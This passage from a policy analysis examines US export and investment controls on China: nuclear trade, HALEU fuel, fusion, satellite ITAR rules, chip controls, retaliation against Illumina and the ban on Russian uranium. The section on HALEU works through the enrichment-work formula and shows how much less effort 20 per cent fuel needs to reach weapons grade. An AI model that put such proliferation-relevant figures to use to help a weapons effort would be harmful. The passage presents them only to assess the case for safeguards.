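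A parallel policy for equipment, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China* (2018), goes further by directing officials to presume refusal for exports related to direct economic competition. This part of the policy protects an industry, because a competing reactor can harm American companies without bringing any country closer to a bomb.

The policy came late for large reactors. All four of the AP1000s China had been building were already connected to its grid, and the Nuclear Energy Institute's *DOE Announces Restrictions on Commercial Nuclear Trade with China* predicted little effect on transfers that officials had already approved. The trade was also small. Firstpost's *Donald Trump administration announces measures to restrict nuclear technology exports to China* reports that China imported about $170 million of American nuclear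 goods in 2017, and that an American official acknowledged the industry would lose sales in the short term.

Officials kept adding to these controls. In August 2019 Commerce put CGN and three related organisations on its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to send them any item covered by its export rules and can expect a refusal. In September 2021 the NRC suspended shipments of radioactive materials to CGN, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Suspends Nuclear Trade With Chinese Group* (2021) describes. The suspension covered deuterium, a form of hydrogen used in both reactors and nuclear weapons.

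In August 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Nuclear Nonproliferation Controls on the People's Republic of China* extended licensing requirements to goods that the United States controls on its own, outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists. These include depleted uranium, graphite and deuterium for non-nuclear uses, and generators and other equipment for nuclear plants. The NRC tightened its rules on nuclear material for China at the same time.

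The Bureau called its rule a non-proliferation measure, but China is one of the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons. The Bureau justified the rule by citing the growth of China's arsenal and its military-civil fusion policy. The rule requires licences rather than banning the trade, so that officials can check that the goods go to peaceful uses. The Bureau expected 588 more hours of paperwork at 29.4 minutes per application, which implies 1,200 more applications, about as many as it later expected from the rule on cytometers and mass spectrometers.

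Commerce took the most recent step without publishing a rule. In the spring of 2025 it suspended the licences of some companies that supply Chinese nuclear power plants, according to Reuters' *US Suspends Licenses to Ship Nuclear Plant Components to China* (2025). Two people familiar with the matter said the suspensions affected business worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Commerce licences usually run for four years, so the annual loss may be much smaller.

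The suspensions came during a dispute over tariffs and rare-earth metals, though Reuters could not establish that they were connected to it. Commerce said only that it was reviewing exports of "strategic significance". If officials suspended the licences to have something to concede in the talks, their purpose had little to do with weapons or reactor technology, and a company could not use evidence about military uses to predict when it could resume sales.

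In July 2025 the United States lifted its restrictions on exports of chip-design software and ethane to China. Mexico Business News' *US Lets GE Resume Jet Engine Exports to China's COMAC* reported that jet engine exports could also resume but that nuclear equipment was still blocked. The Commerce Department does not appear to have announced since then that it has restored the nuclear licences, and the 2018 policy appears to remain in force.

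| Export to China | Agency | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Continued transfers of pre-2018 know-how for large reactors | Energy | Officials presume approval |
| Know-how for safe operation | Energy | Officials presume approval, after technical checks |
| Know-how for small modular and advanced reactors | Energy | Officials presume refusal |
| Components for continuing AP1000 projects | NRC | Officials presume approval |
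| A finished small or advanced reactor, with only the know-how to install and run it | NRC | Officials presume approval for some designs |
| Nuclear technology and equipment for CGN | All three | Officials presume refusal |
| Generators and other plant equipment | Commerce | Licence required; some licences suspended in 2025, with no announced return |

### Small reactors and their fuel

Small modular reactors produce up to about 300 megawatts of electricity, roughly a third of a large reactor's output, and manufacturers hope to build most of their parts in factories. Every American control on reactors already applies to them. The US government also reviews applications to share the know-how to design and make them with China under a presumption of denial.

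A new entry could close the remaining gap, the sale of finished reactors. Chinese engineers could learn something by taking one apart, but the design calculations, materials and manufacturing methods that make up much of its value are harder to recover that way. China also has alternatives, including a small gas-cooled reactor that has been in commercial operation since December 2023, ahead of any American company. A ban would therefore cost American suppliers possible sales and withhold little that China needs.

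The fuel is a more serious weapons concern. Ordinary reactor fuel contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235. Many advanced designs need between 5 and 20 per cent, which is called high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU). Uranium above 20 per cent counts as highly enriched, and weapons typically use about 90 per cent.

These percentages are misleading about how much work remains to reach weapons grade. Enrichment plants measure their effort in separative work units. If *P*, *W* and *F* are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and *p*, *w* and *f* are the shares of uranium-235 in each, the work is:

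*P*·V(*p*) + *W*·V(*w*) − *F*·V(*f*), where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) × ln(*x* ÷ (1 − *x*))

Natural uranium contains 0.711 per cent uranium-235. If a plant starts with it and leaves 0.3 per cent in the waste, the formula gives these results:

| Enrichment of the product | Work per kilogram of uranium-235 in the product | Share of the work needed for 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 144 units | 67 per cent |
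| 20 per cent | 192 units | 89 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 214 units | 100 per cent |

A government that seized fuel enriched to 20 per cent would have roughly a third as much enrichment work left to reach weapons grade as one that started from 5 per cent. It would still need an enrichment plant, and safeguards would give inspectors a good chance of noticing the missing fuel. But it could use a smaller plant or finish sooner, which would leave other countries less time to react.

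HALEU exports already need a 123 agreement and an NRC licence, like exports of any other reactor fuel. But some extra protections apply only to uranium enriched above 20 per cent. Kerr and Nikitin describe one that requires the Energy Secretary to consult the Defense Secretary about the risk of theft and terrorism before approving certain transfers of more than 5 kilograms of such uranium. Many advanced reactors would use fuel enriched to 19.75 per cent, just under the limit. Congress could lower the consultation threshold to 10 per cent for large shipments. This would add one consultation to a licence that the exporter needs anyway, and would focus the extra review on the material that most warrants it.

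A ban on HALEU exports would do almost nothing to slow China, which makes the fuel for its own gas-cooled reactor. Until recently Russia was the only commercial supplier of HALEU, and American developers are short of it themselves, partly because the United States has restricted imports of Russian uranium.

### Fusion equipment and design software

Fusion is the least controlled of the nuclear candidates. A fusion machine joins light atoms, usually deuterium and tritium, whereas a conventional reactor splits heavy ones. Fusion needs no uranium or plutonium, so most reactor rules do not fit it. Existing controls do cover some of its materials and equipment, including some powerful lasers and tritium, which also boosts the power of nuclear weapons.

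A working fusion machine could help a weapons programme because it would release large numbers of neutrons. If an operator placed natural uranium around the machine, the neutrons would turn some of it into plutonium. Safeguards on the machine would probably address this danger better than an export ban, because inspectors could check for uranium at a site that has no legitimate reason to hold any. The suppliers' group could add fusion machines that produce large numbers of neutrons to its first list, and China might agree because the rule would apply equally to every buyer.

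If officials want to keep China behind in building a fusion power plant, the most likely control point is high-temperature superconducting tape, which many new designs use for their strong magnets. Exporters could easily recognise the tape, and officials could set a threshold based on how much current it carries. But manufacturers in Japan and China also make it, and hospitals and power grids may become large customers. An American control would resemble the one on spectral cytometers, where Chinese companies already sold machines above the threshold.

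Reactor design software is even harder to restrict. These programs simulate how neutrons move through a core and how heat leaves it. Part 810 already covers reactor design know-how but exempts publicly available information. Anyone can download OpenMC, an open-source program started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and China has written its own design programs. As with encryption, controls could restrict the companies that sell the best programs while ordinary ones still spread freely.

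Reactor simulation software is easier to download than the evidence that it gives the right answers. Developers get that evidence by comparing simulations with measurements from test reactors, but governments and companies have never published some of these measurements. An American laboratory would generally already need authorisation to share unpublished measurements with a Chinese reactor designer. Clarifying how the existing rule applies to them would probably be more useful than adding a new entry for software.

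### What an investment ban would add

Nuclear energy would pass the COINS Act's "enable" test, but the export rules already cover much of what the Treasury fears from investors. An American venture fund that gave a Chinese reactor company technical advice would usually need a Part 810 authorisation, even if it exported no goods. Part 810 also sets a better test than the COINS Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation* explains that it requires the Energy Secretary to consider how significant a transfer is relative to what the recipient country can already do.

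An investment ban would add control over money, business contacts and help with management. It may have little to stop in China, where two state-owned groups, CGN and China National Nuclear Corporation, dominate the industry and do not depend on American venture capital. A 2021 executive order already bars Americans from buying the two groups' securities, but it does not automatically cover their subsidiaries, some of which are publicly listed. The outbound programme would not close that gap because it exempts most purchases of listed shares.

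The case for new investment controls is even weaker for Russia, because Rosatom, the state nuclear company, has no private shareholders and a 2022 order already bans all new American investment in the country.

Private Chinese start-ups are the exception, above all in fusion. They raise money from investors, and Part 810 mostly does not cover their technology. No current nuclear licensing rule would stop American funds from helping them recruit engineers or find customers. The Treasury would need to know how common such deals are before banning them, so fusion suits the notifiable tier. Both state groups have appeared on the Pentagon's 1260H list, so under the October proposal, listing a technology as notifiable would be enough to block investments in them.

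The United States has made it easier for allies to invest in its own reactors. In April 2026 the NRC moved to exempt investors from India and from members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy democracies that does not include China or Russia, from its limits on foreign ownership, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Eases Foreign Ownership Restrictions, Opening US Nuclear Sector to Investment* (2026).

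### Whether easier exports would bring influence

Supporters of easier exports worry most that Russian or Chinese companies will win the sales that American companies lose. A reactor can run for 60 years or more, and its owner needs fuel, parts and training throughout, so the supplier's government may have influence for decades. Russia's Rosatom is building reactors in Turkey, Egypt and Bangladesh, and Chinese companies have built them in Pakistan. A country that buys from these suppliers does not need US consent to enrich the fuel.

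The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2017), a group that promotes advanced reactors, made a version of this argument to the Energy Department. It pointed out that the United Arab Emirates could have bought reactor technology from several other countries if the United States had refused to do business with it. The Emirates chose a South Korean company, whose design included American technology. The sale therefore still needed American approval, and the Emirates accepted the strictest terms the United States had ever obtained. This suggests that a buyer with alternatives will sometimes agree to tough conditions.

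Faster licences would also solve only part of the American industry's problem. The two newest American AP1000s, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, were about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion. Russia has offered customers state loans, including $25 billion for Egypt. An American company that gets its Part 810 authorisation in one month instead of nine can bid sooner, but the buyer still has to finance the plant and trust that it will be finished on time.

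The number of agreements signed is a poor guide to which country leads in nuclear exports, because a memorandum of understanding may express only interest, while a construction contract can bind both countries for generations. The Energy for Growth Hub's *The Global Race for Nuclear Energy Agreements* (2025), a database of deals by China, Russia and the United States, includes memoranda, some of which governments have cancelled.

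The argument about safety and weapons standards also needs care, because Russia belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and its customers therefore accept safeguards too. Russia has taken back used fuel from some of them, which removes the plutonium in that fuel from the customer's country. The United States rarely offers this. American supply mainly adds a right of consent over enrichment and reprocessing. If Washington drops strict terms to win a sale, it loses much of the influence that was supposed to justify the sale.

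The argument for tighter controls is strongest when a buyer might seek nuclear weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Civil Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (2018), a fact sheet updated in September 2026, warns that the Saudi agreement's terms could lead to proliferation in an already volatile region. Defenders can reply that a joint study at least keeps American officials involved in the decision about enrichment. But other countries negotiating with Washington will probably ask for the same terms as Saudi Arabia.

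Tighter controls on China have a different weakness, because China no longer needs much from abroad. In South China Morning Post's *US nuclear power export controls won’t stop China*, a researcher at an institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences says that American chip controls have "real teeth" and the nuclear ones do not. A Chinese researcher has reason to play down foreign pressure, but the pace of construction supports the claim. China has more reactors under construction than any other country and the second-largest number in operation, according to the state-run Global Times' *China’s environment authority adds nuclear power safety divisions amid industry expansion* (2026). Know-how that could make a submarine quieter may still be worth withholding, but generators and valves for a civilian plant mostly are not. Officials also have good reason to keep approving help with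 safety, since a serious accident in China could harm its neighbours and set back nuclear power everywhere.

The Energy Department could use its list of generally authorised destinations to reward strict standards. It could promise to add any partner that brings the Additional Protocol into force and gives up enrichment, and keep the slower case-by-case review for the rest. Thailand already has the protocol in force, but Saudi Arabia does not, so American companies would have to wait for approval of each transfer of reactor know-how there until the country accepted the protocol's wider inspections.

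## What past controls achieved and how rivals responded

Officials who want to extend a control usually predict that it will slow a rival, while the companies affected predict lost sales and retaliation. Earlier controls provide some evidence on these predictions. The evidence is strongest for losses at home, because American companies publish accounts and investors react to new rules within days. It is much harder to measure how much the controls delayed China, since nobody can observe how fast it would have advanced without them.

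### Commercial satellites, 1999 to 2014

In the 1990s, American manufacturers launched many satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. After some launches failed, two companies, Loral and Hughes, helped investigate, and members of Congress alleged that Chinese engineers had learned things that would also improve missiles. Congress then moved commercial satellites and their parts from the Commerce Department's list to the US Munitions List. From March 1999, exporters needed the State Department's approval under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which also cover tanks and missiles.

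American companies then lost much of the market. CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free* cites a study that put their share of satellite manufacturing at 63 per cent in 1996–98 and 41 per cent in 2002–05. The Space Review, an online magazine, gives their average share of the commercial market as 83 per cent before the change and 50 per cent after it. The two estimates probably cover different satellites, but in both, American companies lost 35 to 40 per cent of their earlier share.

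The timing fits the change in the law, but it also fits other explanations. In 2001 the State Department blamed stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites as well as regulation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. The department was responding to a study by a trade association that wanted Congress to reverse the law. The euro also lost more than a quarter of its value against the dollar in the two years after its launch in January 1999, which made European satellites cheaper.

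The lost Chinese orders give a rough test of how much of the American loss in market share the law explains. The Space Review counted just over half a dozen satellites that Chinese operators ordered from European and Israeli suppliers after 1999, while they ordered none that fell under American export rules. If Chinese operators placed seven such orders in seven years, and operators worldwide ordered about 20 large commercial satellites a year, the Chinese orders would be 7 out of 140, or 5 per cent of the market. Even if American companies would have won all seven, that would explain only 5 of the 33 percentage points they lost.

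The magazine's estimate that these orders cost the American economy $1.5 billion to $3 billion also looks high. That is roughly $200 million to $400 million per satellite, and the upper figure is plausible only if it includes launches, ground equipment or later orders.

Other customers may have avoided American satellites. Licences took longer under the State Department, and a European manufacturer began to sell an "ITAR-free" satellite with no controlled American parts, which a customer could launch on a Chinese rocket. In a 2007 government survey, American space companies estimated that the rules lost them about $590 million a year in foreign sales, which would be about 6% of the roughly $10 billion world satellite market. That estimate could be too high, because the companies had a reason to blame regulation for lost contracts, or too low, because they may not have known about customers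 who never asked them for a bid.

Both calculations leave most of the fall unexplained. Space Foundation's *ITAR and the U.S. Space Industry* (2019) similarly described the total effect as hard to quantify and much of the past evidence as anecdotal. The satellite case shows that a control can reduce sales far beyond the country it targets, but it does not support the common claim that the law alone made American companies lose a third of the market.

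The law kept most Western satellites off Chinese rockets, because nearly all of those satellites contained American parts. China still got satellites by buying them from Europe and Israel and by developing a large communications satellite of its own, the DFH-4, which it sold to other countries wary of American export rules.

Congress took years to reverse the decision. It asked for a review in the defence bill for 2010. According to Breaking Defense, the Defense Department's final report proposed returning communications satellites and many remote-sensing spacecraft to the Commerce Department's list. Congress allowed this in January 2013, and most of the change took effect in November 2014, though exports to China remained banned. American market share after 2014 is a poor test of the reform, because orders for large satellites fell and SpaceX began building thousands of small ones for itself.

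### What American suppliers lost when their Chinese customers were listed

Economists have better data on the controls that followed. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 New York Federal Reserve study revised in 2025, Crosignani, Han and colleagues examined what happened to American suppliers when the Commerce Department added their Chinese customers to one of three restricted lists. They collected 732 Chinese names by hand, 497 of them companies and the rest universities and other institutions, and matched them with a database of firms' suppliers and customers. They compared the affected suppliers with other American companies of similar size in the same industry.

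The suppliers' shares fell by 2.5 per cent relative to what overall market movements would have predicted. That cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, and all of them together $130 billion. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell, and banks lent to them on tighter terms. A follow-up study, *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, found lower returns at mutual funds that held the shares, so some of the cost reached ordinary savers.

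The suppliers stopped selling to the listed companies, as the government intended. They also cut ties with Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared those customers would pass the goods on. Over the next three years, they did not find new customers at home or in friendly countries to make up for the loss.

The $130 billion is a fall in share value, which reflects investors' guesses about many years of future profit, and it is much larger than the sales the suppliers lost in any one year. Most of the listings came before the broad chip controls of October 2022, and the listed organizations include telecommunications companies and universities, so the figure is not the cost of the AI chip rules. The study does not estimate how the controls affected American security.

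An important argument against controls is that lost revenue leaves companies with less to spend on research. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant drop in investment in buildings and equipment. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a 2024 CSIS study of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation, along with opposing work. The CSIS sample is small, and the effects of cutting research may not appear in a company's products or patents for years.

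Export controls have hurt Nvidia less than they have hurt the average supplier. The 2025 restrictions on its H20 chip cut one quarter's expected sales by about $8 billion, but the company still had record revenue that quarter because American cloud companies wanted more chips than it could make. A supplier in a market with weaker demand, such as a maker of laboratory instruments, cannot count on other customers to make up for lost sales.

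*Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, a Federal Reserve working paper, uses a model of trade and growth to examine when a country gains by imposing export controls without other countries joining. In the model, a government that cares only about what its people can consume has no reason to impose them. The case for controls must rest on national security, so it depends on whether they slow the rival.

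### Did the controls slow Chinese chips and AI?

The best rough measure of delay in chipmaking is the time Chinese manufacturers take to match TSMC. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, began volume production of 14-nanometre chips in late 2019, about four years after TSMC's comparable process. A Huawei phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC chip went on sale in 2023, five years after TSMC began making such chips. By late 2025, SMIC's newest process still fell short of the 5-nanometre process TSMC had been using for more than five years.

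The gap therefore seems to have grown since the Netherlands stopped ASML from sending its extreme ultraviolet machines to China in 2019. The controls probably explain much of that growth, but not necessarily all of it, because each new generation of chips is harder to make. Intel was years late with its own version of the 7-nanometre generation, and GlobalFoundries, another large American manufacturer, gave up on it.

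Chinese companies have made progress in other parts of the supply chain. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that Chinese memory makers already produced an older type of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and planned to ship the next generation by 2026. It describes Huawei's Ascend 910C, then the best Chinese AI chip, as weaker than Nvidia's best but potentially able to catch up.

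The number of chips China can make may matter more than how good they are. In June 2025 the official in charge of American export controls told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that his controls worked, and Huawei has probably increased production since. But later applications to ship millions of American chips to China suggest that Chinese production fell far short of demand.

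Critics of the controls usually point to DeepSeek, whose efficient models surprised American investors in January 2025. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) presents DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models as evidence that Chinese developers adapted by building more efficient models and better software. Others argue that scarcity sped up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use their chips more efficiently.

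But DeepSeek trained these models on Nvidia's H800, which, like the A800, the first American limits allowed until the Commerce Department tightened them in October 2023. DeepSeek's success is therefore better evidence of a badly chosen threshold than of what a Chinese developer can do without American hardware. Its founder said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for the company than money.

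By late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the leading American ones, a much smaller gap than in chipmaking. This may be because developers learn from each other's published methods and can buy, rent or smuggle chips, or because American companies would have led by a few months even without controls. Controls on chips apparently delay chipmaking more than AI, since AI developers have many more ways to make up for a missing input than chip factories do.

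*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* also argues that export controls have had little long-run success in stopping technology from spreading. This is probably true, but it only partly answers supporters of the chip controls, many of whom want a lead of a few years during an important period. It is a stronger objection to controls meant to last for decades.

### China's measures against Illumina

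On February 4, 2025, China put the American sequencing company Illumina on its Unreliable Entity List, which lets officials restrict a foreign company's trade, investment and staff travel. According to Yicai Global's *Illumina is on China's Unreliable Entity List* (2025), the Commerce Ministry accused Illumina of discriminating against Chinese companies and interrupting normal business with them. Illumina had lobbied Congress on the BIOSECURE Act, which threatened its Chinese competitors BGI and MGI.

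China banned imports of Illumina's sequencers a month later, on the day the United States doubled its new tariffs on Chinese goods to 20 per cent. MedTech Dive reports that China lifted the ban on November 10, 2025, after the two countries agreed a trade truce. The timing suggests that China used the ban partly as leverage in the tariff dispute. A company in a listed sector can therefore suffer retaliation for a policy unrelated to that sector.

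Illumina stayed on the list after the ban ended, and Chinese laboratories still need government approval to buy its instruments, Illumina (2025) explained when the Commerce Ministry announced the change. The company was still listed in July 2026, so it reported its growth excluding Greater China, according to the *ILMN Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

The company's sales in China had been falling for years before the ban. The first-quarter figures below come from OpenCapital's *Greater China — Total Revenue*.

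| First quarter | Illumina's revenue in Greater China | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $127 million | |
| 2023 | $91 million | −28 per cent |
| 2024 | $78 million | −14 per cent |
| 2025 | $72 million | −8 per cent |
| 2026 | $52 million | −28 per cent |

Revenue fell as fast between 2022 and 2023, when there was no ban, as it did in the year that included the ban. Illumina would have taken in about $66 million in early 2026 if sales had kept falling by 8 per cent a year, or $60 million if they had fallen by about 17 per cent a year, the average rate of the previous three years. The Chinese measures therefore probably cost the company between $8 million and $14 million a quarter, and competition from BGI and MGI explains much of the rest of the decline.

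These losses were small for Illumina as a whole. China brought in about 7 per cent of its revenue before the measures, according to Fierce Biotech's *Illumina sales flat in Q3 amid China headwinds*. At $52 million a quarter, China would account for about 4.5 per cent of what Illumina expected to earn in 2026, a year in which the company raised its forecasts because of strong demand elsewhere. China may also have gained some local production, since Illumina received approval to make certain instruments there for partners to sell to some groups of customers.

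China hurt the United States much more by restricting rare-earth metals. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions on listed companies to subsidiaries at least half-owned by those companies. Ten days later China announced broad new controls on rare earths, and in November both governments suspended their new rules for a year. China's retaliation helped to get the American rule suspended. China had this leverage because American manufacturers had few other sources of rare earths, whereas Chinese laboratories that lost access to Illumina could buy from MGI.

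The dispute over sequencing resumed in 2026. In August China announced countermeasures against six American organisations, including Applied DNA Sciences, in response to American sanctions over alleged forced labour (Xinhua, *China announces countermeasures against six U.S. entities*, 2026). On October 28 the United States banned imports from BGI, MGI and a BGI affiliate, also over alleged forced labour. *China opposes US blacklisting of three Chinese firms* (Ma, 2026) reported the next day that Beijing had denied the allegation and promised "necessary measures".

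### China's draft ban on selling drug platforms

China's Commerce Ministry said on October 24, 2026 that it reserved the right to respond to the Treasury's biotechnology proposal. It complained that the plan conflicted with an "important consensus" between the two presidents but did not name a countermeasure, according to EconoTimes' *China Reserves Right to Respond to U.S. Biotech Investment Rules* (2026). It does not appear to have announced one by early December. A vague threat carries little risk for China and leaves the Treasury free to soften the rule before March 2027.

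*U.S. Curbs on China Investments Put Biotech Innovation at Risk* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that restrictions should be based on "demonstrable risks" and that the proposed ban would harm American patients. Much of its argument comes from American critics of the proposal. It does not mention that China was preparing its own restrictions on biotechnology.

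On October 16, six days before the Treasury's announcement, China had published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would ban or restrict. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar panels and five biomedicine. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the biomedical entries:

- a ban on exporting techniques for genetically modifying pathogens or strengthening them by growing them through repeated generations
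- a ban on transferring ownership of proprietary platforms for making cell and gene therapies, or drugs that use small interfering RNA to switch off a gene
- restrictions on exporting proprietary methods for finding and testing new drug targets in these two fields

The ministry called the draft a routine update that did not target any country. The draft came before the Treasury's proposal, so it cannot have been a direct response, although Washington's plans were already known. Liu (2026), in *China looks to ban foreign acquisitions of critical biopharma platforms*, presents the two governments as tightening their rules in parallel, which is probably the best reading. China now has valuable drug technology to protect, and in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a Chinese professor says the list can stop foreigners from "cherry-picking"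 it.

China's ban on transferring platforms exempts licences and contract research that leave ownership in China. The American proposal also exempts plain licences. If both rules take effect as drafted, an American drugmaker could still pay for the right to sell a Chinese gene therapy, but the American government would stop it from buying shares in the Chinese company and the Chinese government would stop it from buying the platform. Both rules would therefore push companies towards licensing, which would suit China because its companies would receive cash and keep their know-how.

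The Chinese draft would also affect buyers from other countries. The American proposal would let a Swiss company buy a Chinese drug developer, but under the draft China might block the sale if the developer owned a covered gene-therapy platform. The draft would probably not restrict the sale of an antibody company, since its five biomedical entries do not cover ordinary antibodies.

The draft was open for comment until November 15, but since October 16 it has required Chinese exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies with the Commerce Ministry, including licences and deals already under way. Officials will learn how common these deals are before the bans begin. Critics had wanted the Treasury to do the same for biotechnology with a notification requirement.

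### Russian uranium and the limits of a sudden break

The United States was buying roughly a quarter of the enriched uranium for its reactors from Russia when Congress banned those imports in May 2024. The ban took effect that August and runs until the end of 2040.

American utilities could not replace Russian fuel at once, so Congress allowed the Energy Department to grant waivers until January 1, 2028. Waivers are available if a reactor has no other viable source of fuel or if the imports serve the national interest. The law caps imports under waivers at about 477 tonnes of uranium for 2024 and 459 tonnes for 2027, a fall of less than 4 per cent. Congress evidently expected that the country might need almost as much Russian fuel in 2027 as in 2024.

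Russia responded in November 2024 by restricting exports of enriched uranium to the United States, initially until the end of 2025. Centrus, an American company that resold Russian fuel, had received waivers from the US Energy Department, but now its Russian supplier also needed a licence from Moscow for each shipment. The supplier obtained licences for several deliveries in 2025. Both governments let some of the banned trade continue because their own companies needed it.

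The restrictions added to an existing price rise. The market price of enrichment rose from $56 per separative work unit in early 2022 to about $190 in late 2024. Most of that increase came before Russia's counter-restriction and resulted from the invasion of Ukraine, after which utilities in many countries looked for other suppliers. Long-term contracts protected most American utilities from paying the full price immediately.

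China may have helped weaken the ban on Russian uranium. In December 2023, the month the House passed it, China shipped about 240 tonnes of enriched uranium to the United States after sending almost none in earlier years. American officials said in 2024 that they were checking whether China was using Russian uranium at home and exporting its own. Such a swap would let Russia keep most of its sales without any Russian uranium going to American reactors.

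The ban did help pay for an alternative by releasing $2.7 billion that Congress had set aside for American enrichment. In January 2026 the Energy Department divided the money equally among three companies. New plants will take years to build, so the test of the policy will be whether utilities still need waivers as the 2028 deadline approaches. Governments that depend on a rival can use the same sequence of funding new supply, allowing exceptions for a period, and setting a fixed date for ending them.

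### When another country takes over the business

When one country imposes a control alone, it can reduce its own companies' sales much more than it reduces the target's supply. Suppose American companies provide 60 per cent of the instruments that Chinese laboratories buy, and the United States bans these sales. If suppliers elsewhere can replace four-fifths of the banned instruments, the laboratories lose only 12 per cent of their supply, while the American companies lose all their sales to the laboratories. If allied governments join the ban and the remaining suppliers can replace only one-fifth, the laboratories lose 48 per cent.

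Crosignani and colleagues found this pattern. After the American controls, listed Chinese companies formed new ties with Chinese suppliers, and their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more. ASML was among the beneficiaries. China accounted for nearly half of its machine sales in the third quarter of 2023, as Chinese chipmakers bought equipment before new Dutch restrictions took full effect.

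Finding a substitute takes time, and the substitute may be worse, so some delay can remain even if sales eventually recover. Money is easier to replace than equipment. A European laboratory instrument may lack a feature that an American one has, but a Swiss investor's money can buy the same fermenter as an American investor's. The Brookings comment on the Treasury's proposal makes this point about drug deals, in which European or Japanese companies could pay if American companies could not. However, a non-American investor might lack an American fund's knowledge of American regulators.

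The Treasury already regulates foreign companies to some extent through their American staff. Rhodium Group notes that American executives at non-American companies would have to notify the Treasury personally of any reportable deal they knowingly direct, whereas the current rule only requires them to stay out of banned deals. The notification requirement may discourage some foreign companies from investing in China, but companies could also respond by keeping Americans out of senior jobs.

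### Coordination among suppliers

The COINS Act directs American officials to work with allied governments on comparable investment controls and to share information with them. Allies can refuse, and the United States does not need their agreement to add a sector. Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners through the economic security clauses in recent trade deals. The European Union has so far only recommended that its members review outbound investment, and the recommendation does not cover biotechnology.

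Countries used to coordinate export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, where any member can block a decision. Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has blocked many proposed additions to the control lists, and members have agreed on few important changes.

Supplier countries have responded by agreeing on controls in smaller groups and putting them into national law. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed with the United States to restrict more chipmaking equipment, and both introduced controls later that year. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department put export controls on quantum computers, equipment for the most advanced chips and some 3D-printing technology, after several allies had adopted similar rules. Exporters can send these items without a licence to countries that have matching controls, which gives other governments a reason to adopt them.

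The European Union used the same approach in September 2025. Its updated dual-use list included items that most Wassenaar members supported but could not adopt there. Small groups can move faster because they leave out the countries most likely to object. But each government writes its own version of the rule, so a company that sells worldwide may have to check several slightly different definitions of the same machine.

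A small group of countries can restrict an item effectively only if its members make nearly all of it. Three countries were enough for the best lithography equipment. Restricting fermenters this way would require many more countries, including some that have few disputes with China.

### What carries over to biology and nuclear energy

The evidence on suppliers' losses applies well to laboratory instruments. Their makers sell to many Chinese customers, face competitors in Europe and China, and do not have buyers waiting elsewhere as Nvidia does. If the pattern that Crosignani and colleagues found holds, an American maker of cytometers would also sell less to Chinese hospitals not named in any rule, because it would worry about where its machines might end up.

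The delay in chipmaking would be harder to reproduce in biotechnology. It depended on machines that only one company could build and on a government willing to block their export, and biology has few inputs of that kind. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) traces the scientific research behind patents filed in China to its countries of origin and finds a declining dependence on American science. Patent records contain little information about the instruments a laboratory used, so American equipment could still matter even where Chinese inventors don't draw on American research. But the finding weakens the argument for restricting research data and collaboration to slow Chinese biotechnology.

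DeepSeek's experience is the more relevant precedent for drug development because a drug company, like an AI developer, combines many inputs and can often work around a missing one. A ban on American investment removes an input that is easier to replace than an advanced chip.

The Illumina figures understate the risk of retaliation in medicine because they cover a case in which China restricted imports it could replace. Restricting exports of drug ingredients would be more like restricting rare earths, because American pharmacies would have to look for another supplier. The American investment ban alone would not make such export restrictions likely, but it would give China another grievance in a field where it has considerable leverage.

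The satellite case is a fair warning about nuclear sales to third countries. If American licences are slow, or American rules still apply to every component after export, a foreign reactor company can advertise a design without American parts. The chip evidence gives little reason to try to delay China's reactor industry, which already builds most of what it needs. Delaying a country without an enrichment plant remains realistic, because much of the enrichment equipment is specialised and the main suppliers agree that they should not sell it.

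Coordination is easier for dangerous biological items than for most other technologies. The Australia Group, which does not include Russia or China, continued to add items after the Wassenaar Arrangement stalled. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, China can veto restrictions on its own reactors, so any such restrictions would have to come from a smaller group that includes at least South Korea, France and Japan.

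## Risks to research, health, energy supply and weapons treaties

Technology controls can keep a foreign student out of a project, delay a virus sample, or set back the opening of a power station by a year. Nobody records these harms the way companies record lost sales, and they often fall on people who have no part in the rivalry behind a control. Officials can prevent many of them with well-written exemptions. Exemptions are less able to protect the treaties against nuclear and biological weapons, because those treaties depend on other governments believing that controls really are about weapons.

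### Deemed exports and the research exemption

If a scientist in Boston shares controlled know-how or source code with a foreign colleague in the same laboratory, American law treats this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The rule does not apply to colleagues who are permanent residents of the United States, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

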